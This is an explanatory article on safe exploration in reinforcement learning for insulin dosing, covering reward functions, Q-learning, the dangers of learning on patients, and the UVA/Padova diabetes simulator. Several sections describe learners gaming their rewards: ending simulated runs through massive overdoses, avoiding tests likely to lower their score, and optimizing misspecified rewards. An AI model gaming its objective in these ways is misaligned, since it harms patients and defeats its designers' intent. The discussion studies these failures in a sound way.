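# Safe exploration in clinical reinforcement learning: the risk of learning on patients and the offline alternatives

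## Reinforcement learning and treatment decisions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trying actions, receiving a numerical score for what follows, and shifting towards the actions that score well. Much of medicine has the same form, with a series of decisions in which each dose changes the condition that the next dose has to treat. But learning by trial and error on patients is dangerous because a bad choice can injure or kill. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to develop good treatment rules with little or no experimentation on people. They train the program on simulated patients, restrict the actions it may take, or have it learn from records of past care.

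A person with type 1 diabetes may wear an insulin pump controlled by a program that reads a glucose sensor under the skin every few minutes and sets how much insulin to deliver until the next reading. This example illustrates the main terms of reinforcement learning. The *state* is the person's condition when the program chooses a dose, including the glucose level, the insulin still active, and the food not yet absorbed. The *action* is the dose. The *transition* is the change to the next state, and it is partly random, because the same dose on two similar evenings can lead to different glucose levels. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, and a *policy* is a rule that maps what the program knows about the patient to a dose.

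The same terms apply to other treatments, but less neatly. In sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the action is an amount of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure, and the state is whatever the intensive-care record contains. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, calls the state in such problems "an imperfect record of patient condition". The reward is also harder to define. Death is the most important outcome, but it gives the learner only one signal at the end of a long series of decisions, and a substitute such as length of stay can reward discharging patients too early. Insulin dosing suits the method partly because glucose readings are numbers and come every few minutes.

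### Insulin, pumps and the two standard controllers

In type 1 diabetes the body makes too little insulin, the hormone that lets tissues take up glucose from the blood, so the person has to supply it. *Basal* insulin is the steady background dose between meals. A *bolus* is a larger dose for a meal or to bring down a high glucose reading. Too much insulin causes low glucose (hypoglycemia), which can lead to confusion, seizures or unconsciousness within the hour. Too little causes high glucose, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves, mostly over years.

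A closed-loop system connects the sensor, a control algorithm and the pump, and adjusts doses automatically. Anandhakrishnan and Hussain (2024), in *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity*, report that one cycle takes 5 to 12 minutes, depending on the system. Most systems are hybrids, in which the user still announces meals and requests the mealtime bolus, because both glucose sensing and insulin action are delayed. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind blood glucose, and rapid-acting insulin starts to work only after 10 to 15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours, according to Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*. A controller that responds to a meal only once sensor readings rise therefore doses too late, and if it then overcorrects, the excess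 insulin cannot be removed.

Two designs dominate. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller computes the dose from the glucose error, meaning the gap between the reading *g* and a target:

dose = k₁ · (current error) + k₂ · (sum of past errors) + k₃ · (change in *g* since the last reading)

The three constants set how strongly the dose responds to each part, and someone has to tune them, ideally for each patient. The controller is simple and easy to inspect, but purely reactive. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the person's glucose. At each cycle it forecasts the next few hours under different possible doses, picks the plan that keeps glucose nearest the target, delivers the first dose of that plan, and starts again at the next reading. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* describes a less common third type, fuzzy logic, which encodes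 the reasoning of experienced practitioners as rules.

Forecasting seems to help. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe a randomized crossover trial in which personalized MPC kept glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 74.4% of the time, against 63.7% for PID. Five hours after an unannounced 65-gram meal, glucose averaged 181 mg/dL under MPC and 220 under PID. Time below 70 did not differ significantly, so the gain came from less time above 180. But MPC depends on the accuracy of its model, and the usual models are linear or otherwise simplified. Reinforcement learning can in principle learn a dosing rule for one person's physiology without an explicit model of it.

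### Scoring glucose

The primary test of glucose control is A1C, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past two to three months. An average can hide dangerous lows, so clinicians also use measures based on sensor readings for people who wear a sensor. *Time in range* is the share of time glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and *time below range* is the share under 70. The American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024) sets goals for many nonpregnant adults of more than 70% in range, less than 4% below 70 (just under an hour a day) and less than 1% below 54. For older adults, the goals shift towards avoiding lows, so 50% in range is enough, but time under 70 should stay below 1%, about a quarter of an hour a day. The association's 2026 standards keep the main adult figures, according to *Pharmacologic Approaches to Glycemic Treatment*, a summary from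 Montana's health department.

Neither figure makes a good reward by itself. Time in range treats a reading of 40 and a reading of 250 as the same failure, and it gives no credit for bringing 300 down to 200. The mg/dL scale causes a problem of its own, because lows crowd into a narrow band while highs spread out. Measured from a target of 100, a reading of 300 is four times as far away as a reading of 50. Diabetes researchers handle this with a risk function that stretches the low end, which *Continuous Glucose Monitors and Activity Trackers to Inform Insulin Dosing*, from the University of Virginia, gives as:

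f(G) = 1.509 · ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381)

risk(G) = 10 · f(G)²

At 40 mg/dL, the natural logarithm is 3.689. Raising it to the power 1.084 gives 4.116, subtracting 5.381 leaves −1.265, and multiplying by 1.509 gives −1.908. Squaring that and multiplying by ten gives a risk of 36.4. The function is zero at about 112.5 mg/dL and rises on both sides, more steeply on the low side. The risk at each limit of the target range, 70 and 180, is a little under 8.

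Not all papers use the same curve. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, Guy and McConville, 2022) uses a variant called the Magni risk function, 10 · (3.5506 · ((ln G)^0.8353 − 3.7932))². The two curves compare as follows:

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Risk, standard function | Risk, Magni variant |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36.4 | 84.3 |
| 54 | 18.5 | 48.0 |
| 112 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
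| 250 | 22.4 | 17.6 |

The standard function assigns roughly the same risk to a glucose of 310 mg/dL as to one of 40 mg/dL. The Magni variant penalizes low glucose far more heavily and has its minimum near 139 mg/dL, so a learner trained on it does best by holding glucose about 25 mg/dL higher than one trained on the standard function. This clinically significant difference comes entirely from the choice of reward. The constants also vary between papers. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* uses 3.35506 where Emerson and colleagues use 3.5506, which rescales every risk by about 12% but leaves the minimum unchanged. Time in range and time below range can therefore be compared across papers, but raw rewards seldom can.

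There is some evidence that the standard weighting tracks actual danger. The *low blood glucose index* is the summed risk of all readings below 112.5, divided by the total number of readings. In the studies that the review *Diabetes Technology* summarizes, this index typically accounted for 40 to 55% of the variance in significant hypoglycemia over the following three to six months. Because it is an average, a high value can mean many mild lows or a few severe ones.

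### The Q-function

A dose that looks good at the next reading can still be a bad dose, because most of its effect comes later. Reinforcement learning therefore maximizes the *return*, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and its size matters a good deal for insulin dosing. With a reading every three minutes, one hour is twenty steps. A reward an hour away keeps 82% of its weight at γ = 0.99 but 12% at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.9, a reward two hours away keeps about 1.5%, so the learner would give very little weight to insulin's peak effect.

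The *Q-function*, written Q(s, a), is the estimated return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. A learner with an accurate Q-function for the best policy needs nothing else: in each state it gives the dose with the highest value. To get there it starts from rough guesses and corrects them with the Bellman update, applied after each step from a state s to a next state s′:

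Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′))

The maximum runs over all doses a′ available in the next state. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose the reward is minus the standard risk, α is 0.1, γ is 0.99, and the current estimate for giving one unit in some state is −500. The pump gives the unit and the next reading is 250 mg/dL, for a reward of −22.4. If the best action from there has an estimated value of −450, the new evidence comes to −22.4 + 0.99 × (−450) = −467.9, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards it, to −496.8. If the next reading had been 40 mg/dL, with a reward of −36.4 and a best estimated value from there of −700, the estimate would have dropped to −522.9. A learner that starts with no other knowledge can find out that the dose was too large only after it has caused a low.

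Glucose varies continuously, so no table could hold a separate value for every state, and modern systems use a neural network to estimate Q. The network also estimates values for doses that nobody has given in a particular state. These estimates may be badly wrong, and because the update takes the maximum over all doses, it can select a dose only because its value is overestimated.

The reward also needs care because it is always zero or negative in this scheme, so a policy could improve its total by ending the run early. A simulated run ends when glucose leaves the survivable range. To prevent a policy from exploiting this, Emerson and colleagues add a penalty of 100,000 for any glucose below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL. Zhao is wary of relying on such penalties alone, arguing that an optimizer can offset a large negative reward with other gains.

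### What the controller cannot observe

The Bellman update assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. No insulin pump has access to such a state. Its sensor readings are noisy and delayed. A meal that the user forgot to enter is undetectable until glucose rises, and the current reading doesn't show how much insulin from an earlier bolus is still to act. Two people can both have a reading of 150 mg/dL when one has an empty stomach and three units of insulin still to act, and the other is halfway through digesting a pizza. The first may need no insulin, while the second may need a lot. This situation is called a *partially observable Markov decision process*, in which the learner receives only an observation that depends on the true state.

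The usual remedy is to use recent history in place of the missing information. Emerson and colleagues build their state from nine glucose readings, taken at half-hour intervals over the past four hours, and two running totals that estimate the insulin still active in the body (*insulin on board*) and the equivalent for carbohydrate. Both totals reduce each dose or meal linearly to zero over four hours, so a four-unit bolus from an hour ago counts as three units. Insulin's action does not actually decline linearly, since it peaks one to two hours after a dose, but they accepted the simplification to keep the state small. Other groups feed the whole sequence of readings, meals and doses into a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next.

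A window like this is enough to tell the two people at 150 mg/dL apart, provided the second one logged the pizza. It doesn't record exercise, stress or fever, which change the response to insulin. The learner has to treat their effects as noise or infer them from recent glucose readings.

### Online learning, offline learning and safe exploration

The Bellman update works on any record of a state, an action, a reward and a next state, whatever its source. In *online learning*, the program produces its own records by dosing the patient or a simulator, and uses each outcome in the next update. In *offline learning*, it learns from a fixed set of existing records and takes no new actions during training. The clinicians or controller that produced those records are called the *behaviour policy*. Zhao observes that reinforcement learning in healthcare is usually offline because unsafe exploration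 is unacceptable.

*Exploration* means taking actions whose effects are uncertain in order to learn from them. An online learner must explore, because a pump that always gave the dose with the highest estimated value so far might never find a better one. The phrase "safe exploration" was in use by 2012, when Javier García and Fernando Fernández published *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, whose test tasks included helicopter hovering and automatic parking. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues (2016) included it in a short list of problems for AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing unintended harm. They thought it was arguably the most studied problem on the list. Their intuition was that a little prior knowledge often shows which experiments are dangerous, just as someone can learn about tigers by buying a book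 about them instead of a tiger.

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort the methods into two families. One family changes what the learner maximizes. They reproduce an example in which one policy has an expected return of 311 and another 310, leaving aside a small term that both share. The first is better by the ordinary criterion, but in the worst case it returns 44, while the second still returns 310. For a drug dose, most people would want the second. The other family keeps the same objective and changes how the learner explores, for instance by starting it from a teacher's demonstrations or steering it away from actions with a high measured risk.

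Their definition of safe reinforcement learning requires reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, defines safe exploration more strictly, requiring an agent to respect the constraints both in normal operation and during the initial learning period. Clinical researchers mostly meet this stricter requirement by training agents in a simulator or on old patient records, where choosing a fatal dose harms nobody. Amodei and colleagues argued that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, because simulators cannot perfectly capture many complex situations.

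## Why trial-and-error learning endangers patients

### Random doses

A learner that explores at random sometimes gives a dose without regard to its expected effect. Suppose an insulin pump chooses a dose every five minutes and picks 5% of its doses at random. About 14 of its 288 daily doses are then random, or one every 100 minutes on average. Insulin keeps acting for around four hours, so two or three random doses are usually active at once.

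The harm from surplus insulin depends on the size of the surplus. The *correction factor* is the fall in glucose that one unit of insulin causes in a particular person. If it is 50 mg/dL per unit, one surplus unit takes someone from 110 to 60 mg/dL over the next few hours, which is below the target range. A second surplus unit would take the same person towards 10 mg/dL, and any level under 40 is life-threatening. Someone who is awake and notices the fall can offset one surplus unit with about 14 grams of sugar, but someone who is asleep may not notice it.

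In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a learner on 30 virtual patients with correction factors from 26 to 112 mg/dL per unit. One of them, an adolescent with a factor of 49, needs a bolus of about five units for a 70-gram meal. Giving this patient 14 random doses a day, spread evenly between zero and that bolus, would add about 37 units, which is as much insulin as the patient needs in total each day.

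A narrower range of doses makes exploration much milder. *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) limits its insulin controller to zero, half, one, one and a half or two times the patient's basal rate. Doubling the adolescent's basal rate for five minutes adds about 0.04 units and lowers glucose by 2 mg/dL, and random choices average out to the normal rate. In the simulator, Zhu and colleagues chose half of all doses at random at first, then reduced the share to 1%. But a controller this limited cannot cover a meal, so they left mealtime boluses to a standard calculator.

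Fox and colleagues wanted a controller that needed no meal announcements, so its largest dose had to be about the size of a meal bolus. They first tried Q-learning over a fixed list of doses but abandoned it because they found no practical list that covered a day's needs and still allowed exploration without dangerous doses. They switched to soft actor-critic, which makes every training dose partly random by drawing it from a probability distribution, and which rewards the controller for keeping that distribution wide.

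### Doses that add up

A dose can also do harm when the learner chose it deliberately, because insulin acts slowly. A person at 220 mg/dL with a correction factor of 50 and a target of 120 needs two units, and the learner gives them. Half an hour later the reading is about 208, if insulin acts evenly over four hours, as Emerson and colleagues assume in their state representation. The learner gives two more units. An hour after the first dose the reading is about 182, almost in range, and the reward is the best so far. But 3.25 units are still active, enough to lower glucose by another 160 mg/dL, to about 20. Real insulin acts more slowly at first, so the early readings would be even more misleading.

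*Insulin stacking* means giving new doses before earlier ones have finished acting. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, score each action by a two-hour glucose forecast because the current reading doesn't capture stacking. Wang and Gu (2024), in *An Improved Strategy for Blood Glucose Control Using Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning*, account for the continuing effects of earlier doses by modeling the drug's concentration as decaying exponentially.

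A learner that has data on active insulin must still learn how much is too much. In the example, blood glucose falls too low about three hours after the first dose, or 36 decisions later. The Bellman update carries information about the low back only one decision at a time, so the estimated value of the first dose may stay too high for many updates. Multi-step updates carry it back faster by using several rewards at once. Zhu and colleagues use twelve, covering an hour.

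### Years of experience

An untrained network has no information about what dose is reasonable, and online methods have needed a great deal of simulated experience to learn this. Emerson and colleagues report that Fox and colleagues' method needed 7,000 simulated days and Zhu and colleagues' method needed 1,530. Both totals seem to combine general training on one virtual patient with later personal training on another. Fox and colleagues themselves report 16.5 years per patient, or about 6,000 days, for a learner trained from scratch.

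| Learner | Simulated days on the target patient | Simulated days elsewhere first |
|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues, from scratch | about 6,000 | none |
| Fox and colleagues, transferred | about 1,000 | about 6,000 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 30 | 1,500 |

The counts leave out testing and repeated training. Fox and colleagues tested the policy on ten more simulated days after each of 300 rounds of training, which adds 3,000 days. Zhu and colleagues tried four reward functions before choosing one, and time in range after training varied from 75% to 93% depending on the function. Training with each function on a patient would have required another long period of experimental dosing.

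The early part of training is the most dangerous. Fox and colleagues count a test run as a catastrophic failure if glucose falls below 5 mg/dL, a level from which recovery is very unlikely. During the first 50 rounds, or 1,000 simulated days (nearly three years of treatment), their learner, which started from scratch, failed in more than 17% of ten-day test runs. Real people eat sugar to treat low glucose, but the virtual patients never do, so this figure overstates the death rate.

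More recent work shows that long training does not guarantee a usable policy. Ikemoto, Maruyama and Hashimoto (2026), in *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Event-Triggered Control*, trained a widely used algorithm, proximal policy optimization, on ten virtual adults, with 2,000 runs of up to two days for each. They set a very low bar for success: the trained policy had to keep glucose between 10 and 600 mg/dL for at least 90% of the test period on average. Training failed for nine of the ten adults, while a tuned PID controller met this criterion for all ten. The network had no memory of earlier readings, which probably hurt its performance. A variant that changed the dose only after glucose had moved by 15 to 25 mg/dL succeeded for all ten, but it also needed 2,000 runs of trial and error per patient.

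### Keeping only the best version

Performance can also collapse late in training. Fox and colleagues saved the policy after every round and compared three ways of choosing which version to use:

| Version chosen | Test runs ending in catastrophic failure |
|---|---|
| The last one | almost half |
| The one with the lowest average risk in validation | nearly a fifth |
| The lowest-risk one among those that kept glucose above 30 mg/dL in validation | 0.07% |

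The policy chosen by the third method failed in 0.07% of runs and the PID controller in 0.12%, so the policy was about as safe as a standard controller. But the 0.07% covers only the version that was kept. On a patient, the discarded versions would already have given doses, some of them for weeks. A pump that kept learning would always use its latest version, so there would be no final choice. For this reason, Emerson and colleagues judged their online learner on its final weights, and it failed in 13.3% of test runs.

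A trial with a few dozen people over a few weeks could easily miss a rare failure. Fox and colleagues ran 9,000 ten-day tests of a learner that had started from a policy trained on another virtual patient, and saw 20 catastrophic failures. That is 0.22% of runs, or one failure for every 12 years of simulated treatment. A smaller test set of just over 12 years had none. At a rate of one failure every 12 years, a set of that size contains one on average and none about 37% of the time. Shortening the runs from ten days to three also cut the observed failures from 20 to 5.

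### Why a learner might end the run

Zhu and colleagues stop the simulation and start another when a virtual patient's glucose leaves the range from 30 to 300 mg/dL. Other groups do the same with wider limits. Restarting lets a learning algorithm overdose a virtual patient many times and keep learning, whereas a real patient may die or suffer lasting injury from the first overdose.

Restarts also let a learner avoid later penalties by ending the run early, which mainly benefits a policy that has not yet learned to control glucose. Fox and colleagues use minus the Magni risk as the reward, with a discount factor of 0.99. Under this reward, a policy that keeps the average risk at 6.5, about the median for their trained learner, has a return of about −650. A policy that leaves glucose at 400 mg/dL has a risk of about 50 at every step and a return of about −5,000. If a massive overdose causes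 two hours of falling glucose, with an average risk of 100, and then ends the run, the return is about −2,100. That is worse than competent control but much better than staying at 400 mg/dL.

To deter the overdose, Fox and colleagues used the same penalty of 100,000 as Emerson and colleagues. Even two hours ahead, the penalty is still worth about 79,000 after discounting, far more than the overdose could save. On six virtual patients, adding it cut catastrophic failures from 4.2% to 0.2% of runs. When fine-tuning a policy that was already stable, Fox and colleagues dropped the penalty and instead added 100 to every reward, so that staying alive normally earned a positive score. This made the returns more consistent during training.

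### Rewards that leave something out

A loophole of this kind is fairly easy to spot because the simulated patient dies. A reward that omits something important is harder to notice, since the score keeps improving while the omitted outcome gets worse. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an agent that also decides which tests to order. If bad results lower its reward, it may avoid the tests likely to produce them.

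*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) used Fox and colleagues' simulator to train policies to minimize health risk, then judged them by the expected cost of treatment, as a patient who struggles to pay for insulin might. Larger neural networks reduced the risk of low glucose more than smaller ones, but they also used more insulin. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, treatment by the larger network cost more overall. One avoided visit pays for about 4,200 extra units, so a policy can prevent some emergencies and still be more expensive if it adds insulin every day. Fox and colleagues had noted that their reward did not include the cost of insulin.

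*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same simulator with the two goals reversed. The reward counts the cost of insulin and hospital visits, while the real aim is to reduce health risk. The resulting policy saves money without minimizing that risk. Both rewards leave out part of what the patient cares about, and more training doesn't fix that. Pan and colleagues found that more capable learners often made the mismatch worse.

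### Experiments that medicine allows

Medicine already experiments on people, sometimes with drugs whose effects are largely unknown. In a common type of dose-escalation trial for cancer drugs, investigators give three patients a low dose and usually wait several weeks. If none of them has a serious side effect, the next three patients receive a higher dose. If one does, three more receive the same dose. If two or more patients have serious side effects at any dose, escalation stops. By contrast, a pump whose algorithm learns by trial and error may give any dose in its range on the first day and another five minutes later, long before the first has taken full effect.

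Randomized trials assign treatments by chance, as an exploring learner does. The usual ethical condition is *equipoise*, meaning that experts are uncertain which treatment is better, so no patient receives one known to be worse. A random insulin dose fails this condition if clinicians already know it is too large, and a learner drawing from a wide range will give many such doses.

Adaptive trials come closest to reinforcement learning, because they use early results to change what later patients receive. Some assign more patients to whichever treatment is doing better. But investigators set the rules for these changes in advance, and an independent committee can halt the trial if interim results cross a set threshold. A reinforcement learner running without constraints has no such threshold, so it continues dosing after an episode of severe low blood sugar and uses the episode only as another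 data point.

Two other differences seem to me more fundamental than the missing stopping rule.

Patients in a clinical trial can be told beforehand what treatment they will receive. A learner's policy changes with every update, so neither the patient's consent nor the earlier safety record fully applies to the current policy. A trial also spreads its risks over many people and uses the first patients' results to protect later ones, whereas a learner that trains from scratch on one person has to make all its mistakes on that person.

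Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, say that exploring potentially harmful actions carries risks "unjustifiable outside of a formal trial framework". This leaves room for exploration within a formal trial. Whether exploration is acceptable also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A badly timed dose of insulin can kill, whereas suggesting a walk at the wrong moment is only annoying. Zhao points out that a mobile health app can randomize rapidly in ways that would be unethical for a high-risk treatment, and researchers have already used online learning on people to choose low-risk prompts like these.

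### Ordinary care as an experiment

One objection is that clinicians experiment on patients all the time in ordinary care, without recording what they learn. There is a lot of truth in this. For example, a clinician may set a new pump user's correction factor by trial and error. The clinician first estimates it by dividing 1,800 by the total daily insulin dose, a rule that Fox and colleagues also used, and then adjusts it when the readings turn out too high or too low.

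Untested medical practices can also do great harm. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, reasonably expecting this to prevent sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of 743 on placebo. Doctors had in effect been maximizing the wrong reward, fewer irregular heartbeats rather than survival, and had not discovered the harm through ordinary practice.

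But a controlled trial revealed the harm, and investigators stopped it early for these two drugs. The case is a good argument for running more trials, but not for letting a program vary doses freely. Ordinary insulin adjustment also differs from free exploration. The clinician starts from a plausible dose, usually makes small changes, and waits to see their effect. Each change is also the clinician's best guess for that patient rather than a random dose.

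The objection to learning from records is weaker for insulin than for most treatments, because pumps and sensors log doses and glucose readings automatically. A learner can study these logs without giving anyone a random dose. Training on other patients first also helps, at least in simulation. Fox and colleagues' transferred learner outperformed the PID controller in over 40% of test runs before it had any data from the target patient, and none of those runs ended in catastrophic failure. After about 200 days of training on the target patient, it outperformed the controller in 60% of runs. But its catastrophic failure rate had risen to 0.5% after the first 100 days, possibly because it had learned to dose too aggressively.

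## Simulated patients and the UVA/Padova model

Most of the failure rates above come from one simulator of type 1 diabetes, which researchers at the University of Virginia (UVA) and the University of Padova built to test insulin controllers before human trials. It includes equations for glucose and insulin, a set of virtual patients, and models of a glucose sensor and an insulin pump. Whether a policy trained in it is safe for a person depends on how closely the equations match human physiology, especially at low glucose.

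### The glucose equations

Chiara Dalla Man, Robert Rizza and Claudio Cobelli published the core equations in 2007. They divide the body's glucose between two compartments. One is the blood plasma together with tissues that exchange glucose with it quickly, and the other is slower tissue, mainly muscle and fat. Visentin (2016), in *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments*, restates the equations:

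dGₚ/dt = EGP + Ra − Uii − E − k₁·Gₚ + k₂·Gₜ

dGₜ/dt = −Uid + k₁·Gₚ − k₂·Gₜ

G = Gₚ / V

Gₚ and Gₜ are the amounts of glucose in the plasma and tissue compartments, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Dividing Gₚ by the volume V gives the plasma concentration, G. Glucose enters the plasma from the liver (EGP, for endogenous glucose production) and from meals (Ra, for rate of appearance). The brain and red blood cells remove a constant amount, Uii, without needing insulin. Muscle and fat remove Uid, which depends on insulin. E is the loss in urine, which is zero until plasma glucose passes about 180 mg/dL. The constants k₁ and k₂ set how fast glucose moves between the compartments.

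Insulin lowers glucose in two ways, by reducing the liver's output and by increasing uptake in muscle and fat:

EGP = kp1 − kp2·Gₚ − kp3·XL

Uid = (Vm0 + Vmx·X) · Gₜ / (Km0 + Gₜ)

XL and X are delayed versions of the insulin level in the blood. The constants kp3 and Vmx measure how strongly the liver and the tissues, respectively, respond to insulin, and they distinguish virtual patients more than any other constants do. The fraction in the second equation makes glucose uptake level off when the tissues already hold a lot of glucose.

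In *A comparison among three maximal mathematical models of the glucose-insulin system*, Pompa, Panunzi and colleagues (2021) collected values for these constants from several publications and estimated the rest themselves. With their values, the liver of a fasting 70-kilogram person releases 2.4 mg/kg per minute, or about 10 grams an hour. The brain and red blood cells take 1 mg/kg per minute and the other tissues take 1.4, so glucose stays level. At 120 mg/dL, the plasma compartment holds about 12.5 grams of glucose.

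### One meal and one bolus

Suppose the average virtual adult in the 2013 version of the UVA/Padova simulator eats 50 grams of carbohydrate at breakfast and takes an insulin bolus with the meal. This adult needs one unit for every 15.9 grams, so the bolus is about 3.1 units.

The food passes through two stomach compartments, one for solids and one for liquids, and then through the gut. The stomach empties quickly at first, slows down after about a third of the meal has left, and speeds up again for the last tenth. Glucose therefore enters the blood fastest just under half an hour after the meal, at about 6 mg/kg per minute, which is two and a half times the liver's fasting output. Pompa and colleagues assume that 70% of the carbohydrate, or 35 grams, reaches the blood, nearly three times what the plasma compartment held before breakfast.

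The insulin starts as a deposit under the skin. Most of it has to break up from clusters into single molecules before it can enter the blood, and it enters fastest about 50 minutes after the bolus. The equations and Pompa and colleagues' breakfast values give roughly these shares, whatever the size of the bolus:

| Time after meal and bolus | Absorbable meal glucose already in the blood | Insulin already in the blood |
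|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 20% | 15% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 35% |
| 2 hours | 75% | 65% |
| 3 hours | 90% | 85% |

Insulin in the blood then takes more time to act. Muscle and fat respond with an average lag of 12 minutes. The liver's response passes through two delays of about two and a half hours each, so it is still growing three hours after the bolus. Glucose first rises because the meal acts faster than the insulin, then falls as the insulin takes effect.

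In *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) chose each virtual patient's bolus to keep glucose within set limits after a meal. After 50 grams of carbohydrate, glucose has to peak 40 to 80 mg/dL above its starting level, stay at or above 90 mg/dL, and be at 85 to 110% of the starting level after three hours. For someone who starts at 120 mg/dL, the peak must be 160 to 200 mg/dL and the three-hour level 102 to 132 mg/dL.

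### Virtual patients, sensors and pumps

The original model has 26 free parameters, and blood samples alone cannot determine them all. Researchers also need to know how much glucose comes from the meal, how much from the liver, and how much the tissues take up. They can measure these flows separately by adding labeled glucose to a meal and infusing two other labeled forms into a vein. When they built the simulator, the only large set of such measurements came from 204 people without diabetes.

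The developers fitted the model to each of these people to get an average for every parameter and a covariance matrix, which records how the parameters vary together. They replaced the pancreas's insulin with insulin from a pump and shifted some averages to represent type 1 diabetes, for instance by raising the liver's fasting output. They made children more sensitive to insulin than adults, and adolescents less sensitive. But they assumed that people with diabetes differ from one another in the same way as people without it. They then drew 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children at random from the adjusted distributions.

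Random draws can produce implausible patients, so for the 2013 version Dalla Man and colleagues kept only those whose glucose would settle above 300 mg/dL without insulin. They rejected patients who needed unusually little insulin for a meal, and any combination of parameters more unusual than 95% of the distribution. This makes the set more realistic overall, but it may also exclude rare patients who would be the hardest for a controller to treat.

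The controller receives readings from a simulated sensor, not the virtual patient's true glucose. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes models of three commercial sensors, each with a delay, a calibration error and random noise. With a ten-minute delay, a sensor reads about 20 mg/dL too high while glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute. The noise in successive readings is correlated, because a real sensor that reads too high now will probably still do so five minutes later. Correlated errors are much harder for a controller to average out than independent ones. Kovatchev and colleagues compared simulated errors for one device with those of 56 real sensors worn by 28 patients, and found no significant difference between the distributions.

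The pump models deliver insulin in discrete steps, as real pumps do. Kovatchev and colleagues used one to simulate a failure that nobody could test on people, in which a pump jams at full speed and empties its 300-unit reservoir at 150 units an hour. Blood glucose fell from 110 to 70 mg/dL in 37.5 minutes in a virtual patient with very high insulin sensitivity. The same drop took over two hours in one with low sensitivity.

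### Three versions

| Version | Main changes | Scenario it was designed for |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Original model and 300 virtual patients | A single meal |
| 2013 | New behavior at low glucose, and a new set of virtual patients | A single meal |
| 2018 | Insulin sensitivity that varies over the day, an overnight rise in glucose, new sensor errors | A single day |

The 2013 version changed how the model simulates low glucose, the most dangerous part of the range. In people with type 1 diabetes, insulin paradoxically acts more strongly when glucose is low. Dalla Man and colleagues therefore multiplied the insulin term Vmx·X by a factor that grows as glucose falls from its fasting level to 60 mg/dL. With the values that Pompa and colleagues estimated, the factor reaches about 3.5 for someone with a fasting level of 120 mg/dL. The 2013 version also includes glucagon, a hormone that makes the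 liver release more glucose when levels are low. This response weakens the longer someone has diabetes, so each virtual patient has a duration of diabetes as well as an age.

The average virtual adult also changed between the 2008 and 2013 versions. Fasting glucose dropped from 143 to 120 mg/dL, and the carbohydrate covered by one unit of insulin rose from 10.5 to 15.9 grams, partly because the developers changed how they calculated it. The insulin dose for a meal with 50 grams of carbohydrate therefore fell from 4.8 to 3.1 units. Results from the two versions are not directly comparable, but many papers call both the UVA/Padova simulator.

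*Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, a 2026 review, points out that in the first two versions, the same meal produces the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner. Visentin, Campos-Náñez and colleagues removed this limitation by letting insulin sensitivity change over the day in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (2018). Some papers call their version S2017.

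### What the FDA accepted

In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal tests of closed-loop controllers before human trials. Three months later the agency allowed a human trial of a closed-loop controller based on simulations alone. Kovatchev and colleagues argue that 300 virtual patients represent the differences between people better than a small group of animals, and that simulations take much less time than animal tests.

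Many papers nevertheless call the simulator "FDA-approved". *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* describes it as approved and cites this as a sign of high clinical reliability. Frost and colleagues also use the phrase, but correctly explain that the simulator can replace animal studies. Approval is the wrong word because it suggests the FDA found a product safe and effective for patients. Kovatchev and colleagues themselves wrote in 2009 that claiming an approval label was premature. They called simulation "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials".

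According to Dalla Man and colleagues, the FDA accepted both the 2008 and 2013 versions for a single-meal scenario only, a limit that reinforcement learning papers seldom mention. Users can simulate several meals in a row, but Dalla Man and colleagues warn that the results would not be realistic because the patient's parameters never change. Fox and colleagues' ten-day test runs go well beyond a single meal, as does nearly all reinforcement learning training in the simulator.

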